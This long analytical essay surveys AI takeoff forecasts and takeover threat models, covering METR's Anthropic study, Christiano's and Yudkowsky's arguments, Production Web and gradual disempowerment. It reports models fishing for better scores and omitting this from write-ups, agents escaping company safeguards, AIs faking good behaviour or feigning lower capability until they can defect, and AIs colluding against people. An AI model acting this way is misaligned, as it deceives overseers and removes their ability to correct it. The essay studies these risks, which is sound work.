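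Neither came close. Sol's method captured 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. After correcting for that and leaving out gains that broke the spirit of the task, Epoch AI put the figure at 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up did not mention them.

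GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while the study was under way, and the human method was probably in their training data. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. So the models struggled both to come up with the idea and to make it work once they had it.

This is good evidence that AI could not yet run the whole loop without people in the autumn of 2026. It is weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research that people direct, since a person can supply the idea and throw out the bad results. But that checking takes time, and misleading write-ups make it take longer. Mantell and Stewart report another trial, in which Epoch AI gave six models eleven realistic tasks from its own work and concluded that the models could not yet replace its staff.

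Limited chips, the difficulty of finding new ideas, and tasks that are hard to automate slow every company, so they bear mostly on claim 2. Leaks bear on claim 3, because they help followers catch up. Even if a company delays its product releases, information can still leak when employees change jobs or when spies steal a finished model or the methods for building the next one.

### What METR found at Anthropic

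METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has studied the loop from inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

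Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

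Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a twofold speed-up means AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. She reasons that AI improves through more training compute and better software. Suppose that each used to supply half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.

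Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and chips matter equally and only labour increases, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software progress, so doubling or tripling the pace of progress takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra settles on a factor of about ten, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. She compares this to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside.

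Cotra and Naam agree that progress gets harder and that AI has to keep improving to make up for it, but they disagree about whether AI improves enough. In September, Naam wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR reported that the pace had doubled. METR's finding weakens that part of his case, but it does not refute his estimate of the loop's strength, since a process can speed up for a year and then level off.

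Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions how much of the acceleration is due to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain the acceleration, but that finding does not cover chips for experiments. Using Greenblatt's model, Tadepalli concludes that AI's share falls below half. As a rough calculation, if labour and experimental compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55 percent of the extra software progress, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent.

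The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), doubts that AI's help with research is the main cause of the speedup. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to AI doing research. Anthropic's progress sped up in much the same way in late 2025, doubling suddenly and then continuing at a steady rate. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of reasoning models later. Epoch AI has found independently that three of its four measures of AI progress sped up after 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, although several other curves fit the data about as well.

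These readings have different implications for claim 3. On nostalgebraist's account, a large advance at one company reached another after roughly a year, and the second company then took the lead, which matches Hanson's picture of shared innovation. On METR's account, each company's own AI is becoming an important source of its progress, so a gap between companies could widen by itself. Mowshowitz adds that a single jump followed by progress at the old pace could still explain the scores from public models alone, but that the internal models rule this out. If he is right, outsiders would have missed the acceleration without METR's access.

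METR's factor of two cannot show that Anthropic is pulling away, because METR did not make a comparable study of OpenAI or Google. When it included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. And if every leading company has doubled its pace, their relative positions have not changed.

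The finding also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that such a loop should either peter out or run away, with little room between. AI seems to have moderately sped up AI research for about a year, though this could still be the start of a runaway. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company meets a threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained pace, with AI plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks, based on METR's report, that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, though it agrees that those models posed little risk of catastrophe.

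Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In 2008 Yudkowsky thought rival AI projects would be too different to use one another's discoveries. Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could use its discoveries, so it keeps them secret. Hanson was right that the advances would be compatible, but he expected compatibility to lead companies to share or sell them.

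### How much of a head start would matter

GovAI warns that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones. The outcome depends on r and the length of the head start. Suppose two companies have equal numbers of chips, their AIs do all the research and nothing leaks. Each company takes 30 days to double its software efficiency the first time, but one starts later. The table shows how far ahead the leader is when it completes its fifth doubling, which makes its software 32 times as efficient as at the start.

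| r | Leader's time for five doublings | Lead from a one-month start | From two months | From four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 296 days | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.2 | 121 days | 2.9 times | 7 times | 32 times |
| 3 | 73 days | 10 times | 25 times | 32 times |

A four-month head start helps less than having three times as many chips if r is 0.7, but if r is 1.2, it lets the leader finish all five doublings before its rival has properly begun. The leading companies' public models are nearly level and the best open-weight models trail by about four months, so an r a little above 1 could leave the open-weight developers far behind while several large companies stayed in contention. For a single large company to win, r would have to be higher, or the companies would have to be several months apart in ways not visible from their public releases.

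The calculation leaves out differences in how many chips companies have, and a company that is ahead can earn more and buy more chips. It also leaves out theft. A rival that stole the leader's model after the fifth doubling would catch up at once if it had the chips to run it. And software that is 32 times as efficient gives its owner 32 times as many AI researchers, which is an enormous commercial advantage but not enough to defeat an army.

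Governments would need to know the size of the gap while it was still small. GovAI recommends placing auditors inside the leading companies and requiring the companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their models are improving. If outsiders can see only the public models, the gap could grow for months before they noticed, which would remove the warning Hanson counts on.

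### Christiano's new forecast

Paul Christiano has made the most striking change of position. He had been the leading gradualist since 2018, when he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. In a November 2026 interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. He said the risk of an AI takeover in that year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and would be significantly higher if developers continued at full speed. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

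Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario that Christiano described. A swarm of AI agents working inside a company gains effective control of it and copies itself out. Billions of superhuman copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the American government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's overall message as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

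He has moved a long way toward Yudkowsky's view on the speed of takeoff. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and then doubled world output within a year, it would fail his own test for a slow takeoff, because output would not have doubled over four years first. But he had always given a fast takeoff about one chance in three, so he had never ruled it out, and his view of the date has changed more than his view of the speed. He now expects superintelligence to come from continued progress at well-known companies with enormous data centres, not from a small team with a brilliant idea.

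His position on locality is mixed. The scenario starts inside one company, as claim 3 requires. But he thinks that company would struggle to keep its lead, because the leading laboratories' security is too weak to stop others from stealing their models or methods. China could take the system in the middle of the explosion, and the company would then find it very hard to slow down, even if it saw its own AI going wrong. He therefore wants laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep those algorithms secure. Christiano's fear is partly that nobody would be free to stop, whereas the winner of a single-winner foom would be.

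His scenario also separates two leads that Yudkowsky's foom combined, one over human defences and one over rival AIs. The agents must be able to outwit their own company's safeguards to escape, and to defeat the government's defences to take over. They need not be far ahead of a rival laboratory's AI, although that AI might help to stop them if it were loyal to its owners. In 2014 Christiano thought that others were more likely to seize a successful AI firm's assets than the firm was to get away with taking theirs. He now takes seriously the possibility that AI will become capable enough within months to reverse those odds.

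Others have changed their forecasts less, or already expected faster progress. Before METR's report, Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats people at any job probably within a year after that. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In a discussion later in November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 percent, while the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, put it at about 20 percent. They agreed that even a 20 percent chance required a serious plan. None of these forecasts is about whether takeoff will be local, since several companies could automate their research in the same year.

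### A small team with a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, still expects something close to the original foom. He acknowledged in 2025 that most of his colleagues considered it extremely unlikely or already refuted, but he thinks they are looking at the wrong kind of AI. In his view, language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, so their progress should slow as they run out of human knowledge to imitate. He expects real general intelligence to come from a learning algorithm more like the one in the human cortex.

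Byrnes argues that this algorithm must be fairly simple, because its design has to fit into the genome and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. An AI with a comparable algorithm could learn any trade without a company gathering data and building exercises for each one. He guesses that it would need only one gaming graphics card, even for training. A small group that few people were watching could then find the last missing piece and go quickly from an unimpressive program to superintelligence.

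This would restore claims 2 and 3 almost exactly as Yudkowsky made them, and nothing language models have done can rule it out, but the evidence for it is thin. By one rough estimate, a human brain does about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a lifetime. A graphics card that does 10<sup>14</sup> a second would take about 95 years to do that many, so Byrnes needs the brain's algorithm to require far less computation than this. Technologies with a large potential profit also seldom make sudden leaps that somebody could have made years earlier. Exceptions include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Critics add that a working version of the algorithm would probably follow several that partly worked, and that these would attract money and attention.

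The prediction that language models would hit a ceiling has not held up well either. In 2026, models made mathematical discoveries that went beyond the human text they had learned from, though in a field where a computer can check the results. Byrnes could reply that results in most other areas of life can't be checked this way.

If his algorithm exists, the large companies now have a good chance of finding it first, because they can set thousands of automated researchers to look for it. The foom would then start in a well-known laboratory with plenty of chips. But the company would find the algorithm unusually hard to keep secret. It can guard a model that fills a data centre partly because few others could run it, but one employee could memorise a short algorithm that runs on a gaming card and take it elsewhere.

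## Takeover by many AI systems after a gradual takeoff

Byrnes and Yudkowsky both expect disaster to begin with one AI far ahead of everything else. Since 2018, Christiano has argued that misaligned AI could take over even if no project ever got far ahead. His account leaves out claim 3, so he needs another explanation of how people would lose to many competing AIs.

### A slow takeoff that is still fast

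In his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that he also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. If output grew by 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent in four successive years and by 100 percent in the fifth, it would have grown to 2.4 times its starting level before the one-year doubling. The takeoff would therefore count as slow, though few people living through it would describe it that way.

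Christiano's main reason is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, usually comes first, and has almost as large an effect. He applied this to claim 4. If someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it, and made enormous profits in those six months. A project close to a decisive strategic advantage would therefore face rivals who already had much of the same power. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

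Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for growth spurts that had skipped the slower doubling. He found one candidate around 9000 BC. Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300 without having doubled in the 1,200 years before, but it had doubled during an earlier 1,200-year period, so this case was not strictly an exception. Estimates for periods this old are rough, but they give Christiano's rule some support. Christiano never treated the rule as certain, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance to something as extreme as Yudkowsky expected.

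A gradual takeoff can still have a single winner. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is short for decisive strategic advantage) suggests that for much of history a 30-year technological lead was not enough to dominate everyone else, but that it has been enough since the Industrial Revolution. If the necessary lead keeps shrinking as progress speeds up, a lead of four months to three years would probably be decisive in a gradual takeoff. So a multipolar future requires both smooth progress and advances that reach rivals within months.

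### Many systems failing together

Christiano described what could go wrong in such a world in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works best on goals people can measure. A police force can train an AI to reduce reported crime much more easily than to prevent crime, and a company can train one to raise profits more easily than to give customers what they would want on reflection. In his story, improving the measure mostly serves the real goal at first. As the AI gets better, it finds ways to improve the measure without serving the goal, such as hiding complaints or manipulating customers. People correct the worst cases until the system becomes too complicated for them to follow. Then they need AI to make the corrections, and that AI is trained on further measures.

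People could lose their influence this way without any AI wanting power, which later writers called gradual disempowerment. In the second part, Christiano adds AIs that do want power. Training searches through an enormous number of ways of thinking and keeps those that perform well. An AI that wanted influence would also perform well, because that would get it more responsibility. Testing for good behaviour doesn't reliably remove such an AI, since seeming well behaved then becomes its best route to influence.

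Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would by default. His reason for hope was that training changes an AI in small steps, so the AI might develop roughly the right goals before it is clever enough to fake them.

In his story, the influence-seeking systems start out useful and harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company steals its investors' money. If people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into taking burdensome precautions. Hanson, by contrast, expects concrete signs of trouble before it is too late, according to *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*.

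Eventually society depends on so much automation that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. The influence-seekers then have more to gain from a catastrophe than from continued good behaviour. Christiano thinks the catastrophe would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, and the disruption puts others in situations they weren't trained for. Those fail too, and frightened people make things worse. Afterwards, the survivors live alongside powerful AIs that they can't get rid of.

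This scenario involves both ordinary malfunction and deliberate defection. A power cut can spread across a continent without anyone intending it, and engineers can then repair the grid. The catastrophe in this scenario becomes permanent only if some of the AI systems use it to take control and keep it.

The deliberate part of the takeover resembles a bank run. Each AI gains by defecting only if enough others defect too, and a public crisis can signal to all of them at once that it is time to defect, even if they never communicate. But an AI that defects too early gets shut down and alerts everyone to the danger. The scenario therefore requires many systems to have similar aims and to judge the timing in similar ways.

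The timing of a takeover matters less if people depend on AI. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared AIs to 100 billion employees who do nearly all the world's work. If people decided that hiring these employees had been a mistake, they would have nobody else to do the work, and the employees could stop them from reversing the decision. People can lose control this way without any visible catastrophe. In the quietest version of Christiano's 2019 story, military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

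Christiano also wrote in 2019 that the basic problem would be much the same in a fast takeoff, except that it would occur inside one laboratory. He therefore thought a multipolar world was the likely setting for the disaster, but not one of its causes. (The scenario he described in 2026 does begin inside one company.)

### Companies that no longer need people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that competition itself is part of the cause. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells several versions of a story about a "Production Web". Companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction, property and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, because they can close deals faster than companies run by people. They replace their workers,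 who receive generous payoffs, and switch from ordinary banks to digital currencies that regulators can't follow.

For a while everyone enjoys plentiful, cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, the factories are well defended and supply most of what people need to live. The companies gradually use up farmland, fresh water and finally oxygen, which their machines don't need.

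In another version the software replaces engineers before managers, and in a third the banks automate and keep up, but the ending is the same. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that reaches the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Fixing or shutting down a single AI or company might therefore achieve very little.

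His fastest version takes little more than a year. Independent trading programs learn to bargain, plant news stories and buy property companies, and win over the public with free houses. Three of them then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. One expands faster than the other two, but they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors instead of fighting.

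Christiano objected that a company whose AI really served its shareholders could also automate fully, join the same network and produce just as efficiently. He asked why such a company would then use its resources against its shareholders' interests. In Critch's story, the companies' real objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that training has tuned for productivity. This is claim 5 applied to companies instead of a single superintelligence.

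If some companies do serve people, the outcome depends on how much doing so slows their growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the one that ignores people doubles every year. If the other would also double but spends 5 percent of its capital on its owners each year, it will be about 1.7 times smaller after ten years and 13 times smaller after fifty. Its owners would still be extremely rich, and they could keep up by postponing their spending. But if waiting for human approval cuts its growth from 100 to 50 percent a year, it will be 18 times smaller after ten years. Critch's argument is much stronger if human oversight slows growth that much.

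He also describes a "flash war", in which two countries set up systems to detect an attack and retaliate automatically, and a false alarm kills everyone. This requires neither superhuman AI nor AI with the wrong goals. It is a real danger, but it is more like a nuclear accident than the scenario Yudkowsky argued for.

### What replaces the decisive advantage

The table compares the two main scenarios with the six claims in Yudkowsky's case.

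| Claim | *What failure looks like* | The Production Web |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI far exceeds human ability | Kept | Kept |
| 2. The rise is fast | Not needed, though speed adds to the danger | Not needed; Critch tells slow and fast versions |
| 3. It happens inside one project | Dropped | Dropped |
| 4. One project or AI gains a decisive strategic advantage | Replaced by many AIs failing or defecting together | Replaced by companies that trade with one another and that people can't stop |
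| 5. The AI's goals are not ours by default | Kept | Kept, in the companies' trained objectives |
| 6. There is no second try | Kept, but only after a point of no return | Kept, but only after a point of no return |

In both scenarios, AIs can collectively overpower humanity. A single AI that is far ahead can do this alone, but many AIs have to end up on the same side. This could happen because the AIs have similar goals, because they reach an agreement, or because people depend on them too much to resist.

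Human dependence on AI is the easiest of these premises to believe, since a modern city couldn't give up electricity even in a dispute with its power company. But dependence alone isn't enough for a takeover. Everyone depends on farmers, yet farmers don't rule the world, because they compete with one another and have no common plan to do so. The scenarios therefore also require the AIs to have similar goals or an agreement with one another. If no single AI has a decisive advantage, the argument depends mostly on this premise about coordination.

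### Whether gradual progress lasts to the end

In September 2021 Yudkowsky worked through Christiano's post on takeoff speeds, and the two argued about it online. Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI would have weaker predecessors, but he denied that a predecessor with 95 percent of the technology would have anything like 95 percent of the effect. He pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

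Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could leave an easy improvement unused for a very long time. AI companies try to make each system as useful as possible and would make such improvements early. This is a good answer, but it depends on the companies knowing where to look.

Yudkowsky's best example was an AI that wants to hide what it is doing from its operators. If it could hide only 95 percent, it would do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but it would act once it could hide everything. Its behaviour might therefore change overnight even though its skill at hiding improved smoothly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives a similar example with invented numbers. An AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity. Its best plan is to pretend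 to be less capable for a year, which would look to outsiders like a slowdown in progress.

Christiano's own 2019 story contains the same kind of threshold, since his influence-seekers behave well only until society can no longer recover. So the two men agreed that smooth progress can end in a sudden takeover. They disagreed about how long people would have with AIs that were already very powerful but could not yet take over.

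Christiano suggested measuring how long a given AI would need to improve itself to superintelligence. He and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that could do it in two years must come before one that could do it in two hours. Christiano guessed that the time needed might halve each year. At that rate, the two-hour AI would arrive about thirteen years after the two-year AI, which would have reached superintelligence long before then. Yudkowsky wasn't willing to assume that even two years would separate them. He also thought that regulations and reluctant institutions would keep world output on trend until the end.

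Christiano and Yudkowsky each conceded a point about the evidence, but neither changed his position on the main question. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's Go programs were about five years ahead of the earlier trend, then raised this to about ten. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had underestimated how far AI would depart from Hanson's picture. He added that everyone would still die even if a few years of rapid growth came first.

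Christiano had also predicted that AI would at some point double the speed of AI research, perhaps double it again six months later, and again three months after that. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October 2026 fits the first doubling but doesn't show how quickly the next ones will follow. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years. But Christiano's economic test measures AI's effects on the economy, while foom was a claim about the AI itself, so the test could fail because businesses were slow to adopt AI and not because AI made a sudden jump.

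### Do cleverer agents ruin the people they work for?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that many people had told him they now worried less about foom but had new worries that were just as serious. He had earlier told Yudkowsky that foom didn't fit what economists know about growth, and he now told Christiano that his scenario didn't fit what they know about agents, meaning people paid to act for someone else (the principal).

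An agent usually knows things that the principal doesn't, and can use this to get paid more than the job requires. Economists call the extra pay an agency rent. Hanson listed conditions that make the problem worse, such as hidden actions, unclear results and impatient principals, but greater intelligence in the agent is not among them. Many of the models assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still modest. If AI did twice as much for us, he would expect it to waste or keep about twice as much, which would leave us better off.

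He asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who has to hire people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He argued that hiring cleverer people is far from obviously worse for the child, and that anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain why.

The fullest reply is *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), which Tom Davidson helped to write. Christiano told its authors that his story doesn't need unusually large agency rents. In his story, ordinary rents gradually make AIs rich and influential, as trade has made China richer while also benefiting Americans. People become worse off in absolute terms only if a conflict over power or scarce resources follows. The economics of agency deals with employees who shirk, so it doesn't cover this kind of conflict, which is more like an employee saving his wages to buy a gun and shoot his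 employer.

The reply also found that economists had hardly studied the case that matters, in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. A long search and conversations with several specialists turned up only two papers on it. Most models also assume that somebody can enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) had already raised this problem, arguing that we can't count on our institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AIs.

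Some of what Davidson and his co-author wrote supports Hanson. People who couldn't enforce contracts with AIs would soon notice and stop using them, unless they had already become too dependent on them. Competition among AIs for the same work should also keep rents down, and it could be fierce because an AI is much easier to copy than a trained worker. Davidson and his co-author concluded that the research gives little evidence for or against either Christiano's scenario or Yudkowsky's.

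Two English regencies come close to Hanson's example. Edward V was twelve when he became king in 1483, and his uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took the throne within three months. Henry III became king at nine, in 1216, and his regent, William Marshal, saved the kingdom for him. Both regents were equally capable, so ability alone doesn't explain the difference. Their aims also mattered, as did whether anyone could stop them.

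Experiments on AI agents have only begun to address this. A commenter on Hanson's post cited a 2023 study by Phelps and Ranson where agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's wishes in a simple online shopping task. The result shows a conflict of interest between an AI and its user, but hardly a ruinous one.

Hanson's objection succeeds against the claim that smarter agents are always worse for their principals. But he lists easy coordination among agents as one of the conditions that worsen principal-agent problems. The multipolar scenarios require that condition, so the argument again depends on whether rival AIs would stay rivals.

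### Rivals that can bargain

Yudkowsky has thought since 2008 that having many superintelligences wouldn't protect humanity. By 2022 he was imagining twenty of them, with different goals, sharing a world with humans, and he expected them to cooperate with one another but not with us. In his view, humans couldn't join the agreement because we couldn't inspect the AIs' code well enough to know whether they would keep it, while the AIs could inspect one another's. If he is right, it makes little difference whether a takeoff ends with one superintelligence or twenty, because the twenty would act together as a singleton would.

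The AIs would not need to merge or have the same goals. Critch's three factory-builders agree only on boundaries, and each fortifies its sector in case the others attack later. Spain and Portugal made a similar bargain in 1494, when they divided the newly found lands between them along a line through the Atlantic without consulting the people who lived there.

Hanson argued in 2008 that if AIs robbed us, they would endanger institutions they also need. This argument works better if AIs still use human courts, banks and contracts. In the Production Web scenario, they stop using human institutions because these are too slow for them. Once AIs have their own ways of settling disputes, they can respect one another's property even if they take ours.

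But betrayal can also break up a bloc. Suppose ten AIs each control 5 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 50. If the AIs seize everything and share it equally, each doubles its holding to 10 percent. People, who stand to lose everything, could offer 20 percent to the first AI that exposes the plot and still keep 30. On these numbers, each AI would gain more by being the first to inform than by joining the takeover.

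However, an informer would have to trust people to reward it once the danger had passed, and a conspirator would have to trust the other nine. Yudkowsky's argument depends on AIs being able to make promises to one another that people can't match. Present systems give little reason to expect this soon. Even the makers of a neural network can't read its intentions from its weights, and an AI would need far better tools to be sure of a rival's intentions. Much more capable AIs might manage it, or might jointly build a new AI to enforce their agreement. A multipolar start could therefore still make a considerable difference, because people would have some time when the AIs were useful but couldn't yet trust one another.

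### Whether copies count as many powers

AIs that are copies of one another might defect together without bargaining. Suppose 1,000 AI systems run essential services, and each has a 1 percent chance of defecting in a particular crisis. On average, ten will defect. If they decide independently, there is practically no chance that half of them will. If all 1,000 run the same model and respond to the crisis in the same way, there is a 1 percent chance that all of them defect. If four unrelated models run 250 systems each, the chance that at least half defect is about 1 in 1,700.

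Four is a realistic number of leading providers, but their models are related because of similar designs and the practice of distillation. Hanson's best evidence against claim 3 is the spillover between projects, which makes any one of them less likely to pull ahead. The same spillover may also spread faults to all of them, which would make the correlated failure Christiano describes more likely.

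Still, copies of a model with identical weights don't necessarily share a purpose, because each has its own instructions, user and information. Two copies working on separate tasks could get in each other's way, like two lawyers from the same school on opposite sides of a case. Copies would act as one power if training had given them all the same goal for the world, or if each tended to side with other copies.

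Evidence on cooperation among agents is limited so far. The agents that got loose inside OpenAI in 2026 exchanged messages and worked together, though nobody had told them to. This shows that AIs can form a group without a human organiser, but not that they could keep an agreement when some of them stood to gain by breaking it, or that agents from competing companies would join. Governments have started to treat interaction between agents as a separate problem. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers failures in that interaction separately from failures of governance.

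The number of companies or running copies is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent powers. It would be more useful to know whether an AI assigned to monitor another would report it, especially when both run the same model and would benefit from silence.

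## Loss of human influence without a takeover

In all the multipolar scenarios so far, AIs at some point defect, strike bargains or stop obeying. But even if no AI disobeyed an order, people could still lose control of the world if the institutions that run it no longer needed them.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people both because people control them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work, pass on ideas and follow rules. That need acts as a second kind of control, because a system that treats people badly enough eventually harms itself. Nobody designed this control, and it disappears if AI can replace people in these roles for less money.

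Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they make what people want because people spend those wages. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and firms sell more of their output to other firms as chips, electricity and machinery. American households now buy about two thirds of what their economy produces, so a boycott that stopped a tenth of that spending would cut firms' sales by about 7 percent. If households bought only 5 percent of output, the same boycott would cut their sales by half a percent.

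Each step in handing decisions to software can be sensible. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, points out that statistical predictions have outperformed human judgement in some fields since the psychologist Paul Meehl compared them in 1954. A bank that lets software choose its borrowers may well make better loans. Collins wants those benefits but worries about where the process ends, because a manager who keeps overruling good software costs the firm money.

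Culture has also depended on people, who invented songs, religions and political ideas and decided which to repeat, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. Once AI systems write, recommend and respond to much of what circulates, an idea can spread even if it harms the people who hold it.

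States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Taxes on personal income and payrolls bring in more than four fifths of the American government's revenue, and a government that depends on working citizens has to keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or other natural resources and often give their citizens little say, though Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, remains a healthy one. AI could put any government in the same position as a rentier state, able to tax data centres instead of workers and to use automated police that would never refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but a government would have less to fear from ignoring the results.

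Normally one of these systems can correct another. Workers who lose out to their employers can vote for higher taxes on profits, and newspapers can expose a government that takes bribes. In the scenario, these remedies fail together. A government that gets its revenue and its weapons from a few AI companies hesitates to tax them. Public anger might force it to, but those companies fund the AI systems that produce much of what the public reads. A boycott would have little effect on the companies, because by then people don't buy much.

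This argument keeps claim 1, since AI has to be better or cheaper than people at almost everything, and it keeps the irreversibility in claim 6. It drops claims 3 and 4. Claim 5 changes the most, because each AI may do what its owner asks while competition among the owners produces an outcome none of them would have chosen. At least one coauthor of the paper regards this as an additional danger and still fears a sudden one. This coauthor writes in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that humanity could go extinct quickly through a rogue AI or slowly through gradual disempowerment, and that such an outcome "could be more likely than not".

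### Damage that adds up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk comes as one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence seizing power. Yudkowsky's foom is the standard example. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, of the kind people usually discuss as ethical or social problems, until society passes a threshold and can't recover. Her main accumulative scenario is a "perfect storm" of manipulation, cyberattacks, biological threats, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violated rights.

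Whether such harms accumulate depends on how fast people repair them. Suppose that each year AI does 10 units of damage to a society's institutions and people repair a fifth of the outstanding damage. The damage levels off at 50 units. If confusion and distrust halve the rate of repair, the damage rises toward 100 units instead. A society that collapses at 80 units would therefore survive only at the faster rate of repair, even though AI does the same harm each year in both cases.

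In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society collapses, whereas the society Kulveit and colleagues describe could run more smoothly than ours. Her scenario can also begin with much weaker AI, since manipulating voters or helping a criminal break into a hospital's computers doesn't require a system that outperforms people at everything. But a collapse would damage the power stations and chip factories that AI depends on, so her accumulative scenario better explains how civilisation might fail than how AI might come to run it.

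### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that worsens the loss of human influence but none that slows it. He calls them technologically deterministic, meaning they assume that technology develops by its own logic and society merely reacts. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through. On this view, a society that could see itself losing control would argue, organise and fight about it.

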